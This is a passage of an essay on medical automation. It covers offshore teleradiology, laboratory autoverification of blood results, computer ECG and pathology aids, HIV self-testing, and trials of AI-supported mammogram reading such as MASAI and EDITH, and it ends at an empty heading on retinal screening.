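Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston made the best-known attempt to go beyond preliminary reads. Its scanners ran until 8 p.m. on weekdays and all day at weekends, and many late scans went unread until the next day. With Wipro GE Medical Systems and an Indian university, the hospital set up a reading centre in Bangalore. The radiologists there would give the primary interpretation, using the same PACS as their colleagues in Boston, with access to old scans, the medical record and the paging system. Sanjay Saini, the hospital's chief of CT, tried the system on a visit in December 2002 and said that reports on late-evening scans were ready when doctors began their rounds at 8 a.m.

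In January 2003 an Indian-American newspaper reported the plan, and American radiologists reacted angrily. AuntMinnie's *Imaging passage to India sparks outsourcing controversy* describes anonymous critics on the radiology news site's discussion boards who called the plan illegal and unethical and accused the hospital of creating an "imaging sweatshop". Several sent Saini abusive emails. None accepted AuntMinnie's invitation to discuss their concerns publicly.

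Saini replied that the first readers would be American-trained subspecialists on competitive dollar salaries. Radiologists who trained in India would join after two years of further training in Boston. Licences, privileges and insurance were familiar problems, since the hospital already read scans for customers in other states. The arrangement excluded only Medicare patients.

Levy and Yu seem to describe how the story ended, though they do not name the hospital. They say a newspaper wrongly suggested in 2003 that a major teaching hospital was sending scans to Indians without American certification. By their account, the hospital was planning a night reading room staffed in rotation by American radiologists, and it dropped the project because of the overwhelming outcry. The two accounts differ on whether Indian-trained radiologists were ever part of the plan. The AuntMinnie article, which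 quotes Saini directly, is probably the better guide to what the hospital intended. Yale also temporarily dropped its project with Kalyanpur when offshoring became unpopular.

The complaints AuntMinnie reported were about law, ethics and pay. The critics do not seem to have argued that a radiologist has to be near the patient, an objection one would expect if reading images and bedside care were hard to separate. Patients do not appear in the story. Kalyanpur's company now produces three-dimensional images for Massachusetts General's emergency department after hours. The hospital did eventually send work to Bangalore, but it was image processing, not diagnosis.

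### What patients knew

Patients who were not told about distant reading could hardly object to it. In the ESR's 2016 survey, 52.2% of the responding radiologists said patients did not know at all that the hospital outsourced readings. Another 8% said patients did not know this but were aware that the practice was common. Only 8% said patients had to consent. When a company's reader abroad had the right licence and privileges, the American task force had advised practices to consider "whether" to tell the patient, as well as how.

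The radiologists knew just as little about their patients. About 72% did not know whether patients were satisfied with teleradiology, and only 3.3% had known a patient to refuse it. Most patients had not been given the choice, so the 3.3% figure is very weak evidence of acceptance.

Many patients would not have known what they were being asked about. Lavaerts, Vandenhout and colleagues (2021), in *Getting Rid of Patient's Misconceptions About the Radiology Department Using Animated Video*, surveyed people in the waiting rooms of two Belgian hospitals. Of the 171 who had not seen an explanatory video, half knew that radiologists have a full medical degree, and 36% believed that their own doctor would interpret the images. These patients would not have noticed if a radiologist in another country had read their images instead of one in the hospital.

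Lavaerts and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey in a breast clinic's waiting room, in which 86% of patients said radiologists were not doctors and 40% said radiologists played no part in patient care. Breast radiologists often meet their patients, so lack of contact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lavaerts and colleagues suspect that British patients confuse "radiologist" with "radiographer".

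Other doctors can also overlook radiologists. At a breast clinic in Swindon, England, a family doctor was surprised to learn that radiologists did all the imaging and biopsies. Ridley, Jones and colleagues then checked 20 letters that the surgical team had sent to family doctors about patients with cancer, and only one mentioned the radiologist's involvement (*The radiologist in the fast track breast clinic*, 2015).

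Patients tend to say they want access to the radiologist, but in one small study this was a poor guide to whether they used it. In *Optimizing the Radiology Experience through Radiologist–Patient Interaction*, a Chicago study of knee MRI by Phillips, Landon and colleagues (2020), 85% of 48 patients wanted to be able to contact the person who read their scan. The researchers then sent patients their report with a letter from the radiologist that included a photograph and an invitation to get in touch. One patient called and spoke with the radiologist for 12 minutes. Phillips and colleagues suggest that patients may be reassured just by knowing they could call, but it is also possible that patients still didn't understand who the radiologist was.

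Radiologists were more worried. In the ESR survey, 30.9% agreed that teleradiology turned the profession into a replaceable "commodity", while 34.9% saw no threat. They seem to have objected more to the outside company than to the distance. Among the national radiology societies that answered a parallel survey, 60% thought that insourcing had improved the service and only 16.7% thought outsourcing had, although both involve reading images off-site. Members ranked the off-site radiologist's absence from team meetings as the main drawback of teleradiology, followed by poor communication with that radiologist and too little contact with the patient. They ranked patients' feeling unsafe among the least important.

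There is one hint that patients might have minded distant reading if they had known about it. European data-protection law made it difficult to send a British patient's scan to India without the patient's consent. Levy and Yu treat this as a potentially serious obstacle for the Indian companies, because asking for consent would make patients think about foreign doctors in a way they had not before. On the available evidence, most patients never noticed distant reading, and it is unclear whether they would have accepted it if they had.

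### Remote reading in 2026

Remote reading is now routine, but most of the growth has come from radiologists who work from home in their own country. RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology* cites a 2021 survey in which nearly 40% of responding American radiologists reported working remotely. In a survey of 424 breast radiologists published in 2025, a third had workstations at home and read breast scans remotely for about a quarter of their clinical time. These figures count radiologists, so they do not give the share of images read remotely. In Europe, the ESR's 2016 survey found that 68% of members used some form of teleradiology, while 28% said their hospital outsourced part of its backlog and 23% said it outsourced night and weekend work.

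The main cause is a shortage of radiologists. A Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute study of 2.9 million outpatient scans of Medicare patients found that the time between a scan and its interpretation rose 27% between 2023 and 2024 (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise*, 2026). Large companies are buying teleradiology firms. In August 2026 the American group Radiology Partners agreed to acquire Everlight Radiology, which reads scans for hospitals in Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa (Imaging Technology News, *Radiology Partners Acquires Everlight Radiology*, 2026).

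Despite the shortage, Medicare still does not cover final reads from abroad. *Services Provided Outside the United States*, guidance for doctors from the Medicare contractor Noridian, still states the general exclusion, with a few exceptions, mainly for hospital care in emergencies or near the border. Kalyanpur is still asking for a change, arguing that a reader's location should not matter if the reader meets the regulatory requirements. Even in 2003, a radiologist abroad with the right licence and privileges could legally give a final read for a privately insured patient if the insurer would pay.

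Within the United States, Medicare now pays radiologists who read at home, even when they work for a practice in another state, and bases the payment on where they live (Phil West, *CMS and Medicare Administrators Offer Guidance on Telemedicine and Teleradiology Billing*, 2026). To address the radiologist shortage, the ACR's *Sustaining Radiology for the Future* favors bringing foreign-trained doctors into the American system and holding them to American standards, rather than sending scans abroad.

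Remote reading can even increase contact between radiologist and patient. At community hospitals around Ottawa, technologists take diagnostic mammograms and ultrasound images, and a breast radiologist in the city checks them online and can ask for more views before the patient leaves. The technologist tells the patient if the result is benign, and the radiologist explains by video if a biopsy is needed. Jean Seely, who runs the service, says patients are grateful to be able to talk to the radiologist. Some still have to come back because the radiologist cannot examine them by video.

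### What carries over to AI

Teleradiology is good evidence that images can be read away from the patient. It is much weaker evidence that people will accept a machine reader, because the remote reader was still a licensed human whom a hospital had vetted and a patient could, in principle, sue.

Firm B is probably the closest parallel to an AI reader. Its radiologists were fully trained, and an American doctor would have reread every scan the next morning, but the insurance market would not support unsupervised overnight reports from people without American credentials. An AI system that sent its own reports to an emergency room at night would be in a similar position, since it cannot hold a licence or be struck off. Firm A did the same interpretive work from the same country and found customers. The division between interpretive and relational work therefore cannot explain the difference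 between the two companies, but accountability explains it well.

Some of the barriers to offshoring would be lower for AI. India's shortage of trained radiologists was one of the biggest limits on offshoring, but a hospital can run as many copies of a program as it can pay for. Medicare's rule on location would not matter if the software ran on computers in the United States.

Cost is a less certain advantage. The ACR's ethics committee told the task force that it is unethical for radiologists to sign a report in a way that falsely implies they interpreted the images. If the same principle applies to software, a radiologist who signs an AI system's report must also read the scan or make clear that the software read it. Reading the scan again would use up much of the time the software saved, as it did with the nighthawk companies.

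Teleradiology can also make training harder. A senior British radiologist told Levy and Yu that if hospitals sent away all the simple spine scans, trainees would have too few normal examples to learn from and to compare with difficult ones. Trainees would have much the same problem if the simple scans went to AI instead of to Bangalore.

The evidence about patients is the least useful part of the teleradiology case. Their silence about radiologists reading their scans remotely could mean that they approve, do not care or do not know. Silence about AI will be equally ambiguous wherever hospitals use it to read scans without telling patients.

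## Laboratory medicine: results released without a human reader

In teleradiology a radiologist still read every scan, but laboratory software now releases many test results that nobody has looked at. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese laboratory group that sends out about 80,000 reports a day in this way. If the woman recalled after her mammogram needed an operation, the hospital would probably test her blood first, and she could well receive results released this way.

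In autoverification, software compares each laboratory result with a list of rules, releases it if it passes them all, and holds it for a person if it fails any. For results that pass, the software replaces the human reader rather than assisting one. Its interpretive work is narrow, though. It checks whether a number is believable, and the doctor who ordered the test decides what the number means for the patient.

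### Checking one potassium result

Potassium is a useful example because too much or too little can stop the heart, and a badly handled blood sample can easily give a false reading. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* (Çinpolat, 2026) lists the rules at a Turkish university hospital. The software there applies them all at once, but they are easier to follow one at a time.

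Some checks concern the analyser itself. It measures control samples with a known potassium content, and the software stops releasing results if those readings are wrong. The analyser also reports clots and other faults, and estimates how many red blood cells have burst in the sample, because burst cells release potassium and raise the reading.

The software then checks the result against the reference range, the span of values usual in healthy people. If the patient had a potassium test in the previous 90 days, the software also compares the two results and holds the new one if it differs by more than 14.4%. This "delta check" can catch a tube with the wrong patient's name on it. The limit comes from a formula:

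$$RCV = Z \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_W^2}$$

$RCV$ is the largest change that chance would plausibly explain, $CV_A$ is the analyser's imprecision, $CV_W$ is the natural variation within one person, and $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. A limit of 14.4% implies a combined variation of about 5.2%. A patient whose potassium has not really changed will still fail this check about one time in twenty.

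Other rules compare potassium with other tests on the same sample, since some combinations suggest that the sample is spoiled. Critical values are so high or low that the patient may be in immediate danger. Hospital staff alert the clinician to these and check them by hand.

The table applies the rules to six invented results, using an illustrative reference range of 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L. The critical limits, 2.8 and 6.0, are the medians that *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* (Shah, Dohner and colleagues, 2025) reports for 50 American medical centres.

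| Potassium today | Six weeks ago | Other findings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 4.1 | None | Software releases it and nobody looks |
| 4.9 | 4.1 | None | Held: within the range, but up 19.5% |
| 5.3 | 5.2 | None | Held: stable, but above the range |
| 4.4 | 4.1 | Many burst red cells | Held: the true value is probably lower |
| 6.3 | 4.1 | Glucose 35 mg/dL, few burst cells | Held: critical, but probably an old sample |
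| 6.3 | 4.1 | Glucose 95 mg/dL, few burst cells | Held: critical and probably real, so the laboratory alerts the clinician |

The last two results have the same potassium level but probably very different causes. Blood cells that stand too long in the tube use up glucose and leak potassium, so a high potassium with a very low glucose often means the sample arrived late. A doctor who saw only the potassium of 6.3 might treat a healthy person for a dangerous condition.

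### How much goes out unseen, and what goes wrong

At Çinpolat's hospital the software released 71% of results, but only 21% of tubes went through without a person seeing any of their results. Specialists therefore still looked at something from most patients. One tube is usually used for many tests, and a reference range normally excludes 5% of healthy people. A healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the range.

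Other laboratories release more. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) found that 77% to 85% of results passed, depending on how wide they set the limits, and 64% to 68% for potassium. Krasowski, Davis and colleagues (2014) report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* that the share at the University of Iowa rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The gap seems to come mostly from policy. The two Turkish laboratories hold abnormal results, while Iowa mainly holds results that show signs of a faulty measurement and releases a high percentage of even critical values without review.

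It is much harder to find out how many released results were wrong. Çinpolat could not calculate a rate because nobody compared the software's decisions with a person's for every sample. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of 4,540 released results and found no missed errors. This is reassuring, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Jin and colleagues describe more than 3.5 million automatic reports without a clinical complaint. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a doctor who receives a slightly wrong number usually has no way of knowing.

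Most of the failures that laboratories describe come from the rules and the connections between machines. Jin and colleagues tested 833 rules and deleted 51, often because of human errors such as a letter in the wrong case. Çinpolat's laboratory at first allowed potassium and similar tests a margin beyond the reference range. Small changes in voltage or water quality then shifted some results slightly, and the software passed them until a person noticed during the trial period. Titus (2022) reports a failure at the Mayo Clinic after its system went live. A new instrument used a different message for burst red cells, which the software did not recognise, so three tests went unprotected until a technician saw a result that should have been held.

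Human reviewers also differ in which reports they would hold. Ünlü Gül and colleagues gave seven reviewers 255 reports the software had released. One reviewer would have held 6 and another 45. Each reviewer would also have released between 23 and 48 of the 73 reports the software held. It is therefore difficult to tell from this comparison whether the software or the reviewers made more mistakes.

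### The call about a dangerous result

The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a laboratory to "immediately alert" whoever ordered a test when the result suggests imminent danger to life, so entering a critical value in the patient's record is not enough. The regulation does not mention a telephone, but laboratories have usually used one. *Critical insights* (2026) cites a study of 121 institutions in which staff took about four minutes to notify someone, and 96% of the calls included a read-back, where the listener repeats the result to confirm it.

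Alerting clinicians to a critical value may matter more than doing it by telephone. *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* found that the telephone was still the most common method in China, but more than half of the laboratories also used computer systems. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese hospital that sends critical values straight to clinical staff by computer. Staff acknowledged the 53,639 alerts in a median of 35 seconds, and 94.57% of them within 15 minutes. The emergency department missed the 15-minute target for 9.53% of its alerts. An acknowledgement only records that someone responded, and the study did not measure how soon patients were treated.

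Automation seems to have drawn little public objection where results are standardised and easy to check, and many laboratories still have a person call about dangerous results. This only weakly supports the common prediction. Because the call goes to a doctor or nurse rather than the patient, and is meant to speed treatment, it fits the idea that stakes determine where people stay involved better than the idea that patients want human contact. Patients also have little reason to know that software released their results, even if they later read them on a patient portal, so, as with teleradiology, their lack of objection may not mean they accept it.

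### Blood cells, cervical smears and heart tracings

Automation stopped partway in tasks where the finding is a judgement about a shape or pattern and there is no simple number to check.

Blood counts come closest to the potassium case. Machines count and size the cells, and *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* gives published autoverification rates of 63% to 81%. When the analyser reports an abnormal pattern, a technologist may look at a smear, a drop of blood spread on a glass slide. Software now does part of this work. CellaVision has had an automated white-cell classifier before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 2001, according to *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. The same source counts 25 authorisations for analysers of blood and other body fluids. The technologist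 normally confirms or corrects the software's sorting, probably because the cells that matter most are rare and mistakes have serious consequences. A quarter of the medical centres in Shah and colleagues' survey list blasts, the immature cells seen in leukaemia, among the findings that need an urgent alert.

Cervical smears were much harder to automate. Attempts began in the 1950s, and *A pap-smear analysis tool (PAT) for detection of cervical cancer* describes several that never reached the market. The American Cytoanalyzer, which judged cells by the size and darkness of the nucleus, made too many mistakes on individual cells. Japan's CYBEST gave promising results in large field trials but never became a product. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* explains that thick smears that dried unevenly were a problem for many early devices until the 1990s, when laboratories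 began fixing the cells in liquid before making the slide.

PAPNET, one of the first commercial systems, only rechecked slides that a person had already judged negative, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*. A second check can find missed cancers, but it adds a cost without replacing the first check, which probably made such machines hard to sell.

Later systems divided the work differently. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which American regulators approved in 2003, picks the 22 areas of a slide that most need attention. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to examine cells, looks at those areas and screens the whole slide if any cells are abnormal. FocalPoint, approved in 2008, picks ten areas. These systems save time searching slides, but some reviews have questioned whether they are worth their cost.

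American law also requires people in this process. Under eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, current to August 2026, a supervisor must confirm abnormal cervical slides and sign the report, and another qualified person must recheck at least 10% of the negative cases. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit suggests that regulators saw tired readers as a danger, but the rules still make a person responsible for every abnormal finding.

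Automation of the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, went furthest in the sense that the machine prints a diagnosis. Hospitals began using computer readings in the early 1970s. One type of program measured the height and length of each wave and applied a decision tree to the measurements, according to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*. The computer readings help doctors who see few ECGs, but a doctor still signs each reading.

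There are good reasons for the signature. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, the computer misread about 39% of tracings from 526 patients. But the errors are unevenly spread. In an emergency department study, *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, cardiologists found no major heart attacks among the tracings the computer had called normal. In a study cited in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, the computer detected only 58 of 100 major heart attacks on ambulance ECGs. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the computer's most common statements in the missed cases were that the data were too poor to interpret or that the tracing was abnormal but unconfirmed, not that it was normal.

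A hospital could therefore release normal ECGs automatically and hold the rest for a doctor, as laboratories do with potassium results. The evidence on accuracy does not clearly rule this out, so habit and the wish to have a doctor responsible may be as good an explanation as safety for why doctors sign normal ECGs.

A doctor's signature is also an imperfect safeguard. In Swedish primary care, software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter, two disturbances of heart rhythm, in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors failed to correct 36 of these errors, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding (*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*). Newer AI may make checking harder. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses faint patterns linked to future disease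 that human readers are poorly equipped to see. A doctor who takes responsibility for such a finding cannot confirm it by looking at the tracing.

### Tissue slides in 2026

AI has not replaced the pathologist who would read the recalled woman's biopsy. Laboratories first had to digitize glass slides, and the cost of scanners and data storage still slows them down. Some products with impressive labels only help with this step. Pathology in Practice's *PathAI DP platform receives FDA clearance for primary diagnosis* reports that PathAI's AISight Dx is cleared for "primary diagnosis", but this only means that a pathologist may diagnose from a screen instead of a microscope.

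Other authorised systems do analyse the tissue. Paige Prostate helps pathologists find prostate cancer, and Citeline's *Another Set Of Eyes* describes it as the first software of its kind the FDA authorised. Ibex Prostate Detect flags suspicious slides and marks the areas of concern on a coloured map. ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared in May 2026, estimates the likely course of a breast cancer.

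Paige Prostate has good evidence behind it. When 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies, they found 88.7% of the cancers without the software and 96.6% with it, missing about 70% fewer, according to *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (2026). The makers of Ibex Prostate Detect say it found cancer in 13% of a group of patients whom pathologists had first diagnosed as benign (CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect*). If such figures are typical, reading biopsies without AI may soon look riskier than reading them with it. But the Paige trial compared pathologists with and without the software, so it does not show how safe the software would be alone.

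None of these systems is authorised to issue a diagnosis by itself in the United States. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) reviews four authorised devices, all of which the manufacturers present as support for the pathologist, and notes that this simplifies the testing regulators expect. The law would block a product that issued diagnoses by itself anyway, because a qualified person must sign each tissue report, and an electronic signature needs the approval of the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. The potassium software faces no such rule. Both tasks are interpretive, so something else must explain the difference in treatment, such as stakes, accountability or how easily someone can check the answer.

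Automation does not appear to have created a surplus of laboratory staff. LabMedica's *FDA-Cleared Digital Pathology Platform Expands Interoperability for Primary Diagnosis* (August 2026) described a shrinking pathologist workforce and rising cancer cases, though it gave no figures. Çinpolat and Titus both give staff shortages as a reason for automating blood results. Automation has more clearly changed what staff do. They spend less time approving ordinary results and more on those the software holds, and somebody has to write and test the rules. In Jin and colleagues' laboratories, setting up and testing 65 rules for hepatitis B took 275 hours, even with a system designed to speed this up.

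### Tests that people read at home

With a home test, the user reads the strip and no doctor or nurse discloses the result, so no professional does either the interpretive or the relational work. Home pregnancy tests have been sold since the 1970s, and a positive result can be some of the most important news of a person's life. The strip is easy to read, though, and a user who doubts it can repeat the test or see a doctor.

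HIV was a harder case, because many people feared that a positive result without counselling would lead to suicide, violence or a failure to seek treatment. The United States approved its first HIV test for users to read themselves in 2012. *A Review of the Evidence of Harm from Self-Tests* (Brown, Djimeu and Cameron, 2014) looked at other self-tests that had raised similar worries, and found much discussion of possible harm but very little evidence that it happened.

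People also seem to fear for others more than for themselves. In a Kenyan survey cited in *Public readiness for HIV self-testing in Kenya*, 32% of respondents thought that people might commit suicide after a positive home test, while 2% said they would do so themselves. Even 2% would be alarming if it came true, but survey answers are a poor guide to what people would do after a real diagnosis. In another Kenyan sample, 83% of women and 79% of men said they would seek counselling after a self-test. Many of these people would accept reading their result from a strip but would still want to talk to a person afterwards.

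Evidence from actual use is more reassuring. In SELPHI, a randomised trial of HIV self-testing among men who have sex with men in England and Wales, 4% of those who completed the exit survey reported some harm (*Understanding experiences of potential harm among MSM (cis and trans)*). One man had a false negative result, possibly because he tested too soon after infection. The self-test takes longer than a clinic's test to detect a new infection, so he could have been misled even if he read the strip correctly. A nurse might have asked when he was last at risk.

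People still worry about what happens when someone learns of a positive result alone. In *Navigating HIV self-testing* (2026), young people in Uganda said that such a person might become suicidal. In *Acceptability of HIV self-testing among sexual health service providers* (2026), the manager of a team of sexual health nurses in Ontario described people who had tested positive and waited a year before asking for help. She did not say whether they had tested at home. People who get their results in a clinic may also leave without seeking help, but the clinic knows whom to call.

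## AI reading of medical images in practice

Laboratories routinely release blood results that nobody has looked at, but hospitals almost never do the same with images. A radiologist still signs nearly every report, even when software has done part of the reading. The table ranks the ways hospitals use AI by how much of the radiologist's work the software does.

| Level of use | What the software does | Example | Who signs |
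|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of the worklist | Moves suspected emergencies up the queue | Aidoc's alerts | The radiologist who reads the scan |
| Second reader | Marks areas that the radiologist may have missed | Transpara, for mammograms | The radiologist |
| Replacing one of two readers | Takes the place of the second radiologist | Lunit Insight, for mammograms | The remaining radiologist, or a panel if the two readings differ |
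| Drafting the report | Writes text for the radiologist to edit | Rad AI | The radiologist |
| Autonomous reading | Issues the finding itself | IDx-DR, for photographs of the retina | Nobody |

American regulators mainly distinguish autonomous tools, in the last row, from assistive ones. Mousa explains that the maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that the tool performs as well as products already on sale. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the software will reject blurry images, images from unusual scanners and anything else outside its competence. Without a human reader, a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

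### Tools that assist a radiologist

Triage software changes when a radiologist reads a scan, but the radiologist still reads it. Hospitals seem keen on triage software and other diagnostic AI. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that twelve American health systems have joined with Aidoc to develop the use of diagnostic AI. A patient with a brain bleed clearly gains if the scan is read before routine ones, but the radiologist may not. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that triage and detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which alerts are false.

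Second readers have the longest history, and it shows that doctors can widely adopt a tool that doesn't help patients. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists about $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on roughly 74% of American mammograms. Researchers had already analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Early trials had been favourable, so many radiologists probably believed the software worked, but their use of it was much more consistent with the payment than with the results.

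Part of the problem was that radiologists relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts and found barely half of the cancers. A second group read the same films without prompts and found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that readers took unmarked films to be clean.

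Better software does not remove this risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews newer experiments in which readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed bad advice. Most of this evidence comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size of the effect in ordinary hospital work is uncertain.

Report drafting is the newest form of assistance. Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI, Yale New Haven Health System Collaborate on New Reporting System* (2026) describes a plan to install Rad AI's software at five hospital campuses and more than 16 outpatient centres. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Rad AI's tools write the conclusions section of a report, and the company says they save close to an hour per shift.

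Aidoc's First Read, which is still investigational, goes further by interpreting the images and drafting the whole report. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) covers a company study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which independent specialists judged reports without knowing which ones had begun as AI drafts. This design is a fair test of the final report, but it does not measure how often the radiologist had to correct the draft, which a hospital would need to know before letting the software report alone.

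About half of American radiologists use AI in some form. That figure includes both radiologists who see an occasional alert and those who edit AI drafts all day, so it is a poor measure of how much reading AI does. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the best evidence on whether AI can replace human readers, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. These programmes can replace one reader with AI and still have a person read every image.

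Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University tested AI-supported mammogram reading in Sweden in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that the women would have noticed no difference, since the examination itself was the same.

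The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the detection rates that Sánchez reports and the counts from Lund University.

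| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Number of interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Number of invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

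MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Lång's team decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with usual reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so it passed narrowly. Lund University also reports the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, which is accurate as a count, but the confidence interval includes 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

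The rise in sensitivity is firmer. In the table, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, a sensitivity of about 80.5% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55)). The same calculation gives about 74% for two radiologists. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found with AI, since interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore would probably not have been found within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screen, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Lund University says that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is compatible with both possibilities. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

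The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings, about 1.12 per woman instead of two, which implies that roughly one mammogram in eight still had two readers. False alarms did not increase. If anything, women recalled by the AI-supported service were more likely to have cancer than women recalled in the usual way.

MASAI does not show that the remaining radiologist is unnecessary. In a Norwegian comparison, the version of Transpara that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 12.9%, and nobody would have read them if the programme had removed radiologists from the lower scores. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. Both versions also gave it to about 45% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught. The software and the radiologists evidently miss different cancers,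 which is a good reason to keep both for now.

The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. According to AuntMinnie, researchers at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital used Lunit's software on the mammograms of 55,581 women and found that one radiologist plus AI performed comparably to two radiologists. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but adding a third reader increases the work. Each woman's images went through every arrangement, which made the comparison efficient but provided less direct evidence than MASAI of what happens to women whose care depends on the AI.

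### New screening results and trials in 2026

Some researchers now propose using software without any human reader for part of the screened population. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 examinations in Norway's programme. The study's researchers estimated that sending only the high-risk scans to radiologists could cut human reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In a programme where two people read each scan, removing one reader would cut reading by only half, so a 70% cut would leave at least 40% of scans with no human reader.

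Whether missing 2.7% of cancers is acceptable depends on the comparison. If screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the software would miss about 16 for every 100,000 women screened. In MASAI, two radiologists reading each mammogram missed about 176 per 100,000 that later appeared as interval cancers. The added harm looks small by comparison, and radiologists might offset it by spending the time saved on difficult cases. But the Norwegian study was retrospective, so no women were sent home based on the software's reading.

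AI can also create new work. In December, Hall (2026) reported on the ScreenTrustMRI trial in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. Software in the trial identified women at high risk of breast cancer despite negative mammograms. Those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who did not. This may be the more valuable use of AI in screening, but it adds MRI scans that somebody has to read.

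England launched a much larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), in November 2026 with £10 million of funding. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are expected to take part over three years. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. One keeps the two human readers, another replaces the second reader with AI, and the third follows MASAI's approach, which uses AI to decide whether a mammogram needs one reader or two. At least one person reads every image, and at least two people make the final decision about a cancer.

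In EDITH, an arm will count as better if it finds at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and its false alarms will count as acceptable if it recalls no more than two extra women per 1,000. Each centre will use one approved AI product, chosen at random, which should show whether MASAI's results depended on Transpara or on Swedish mammograms.

EDITH will also record how many women opt out and why. The screening invitation tells women about the trial, and they take part unless they opt out. Opting out takes some effort, so a low opt-out rate would be modest evidence that women accept AI reading, but it would be better evidence than the lack of objections from women who were never told about it.

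British radiologists have reacted calmly. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Their calm may partly reflect this shortage, since radiologists have little to fear from losing half of their screening work when there are too few of them.

### Autonomous reading of the retina

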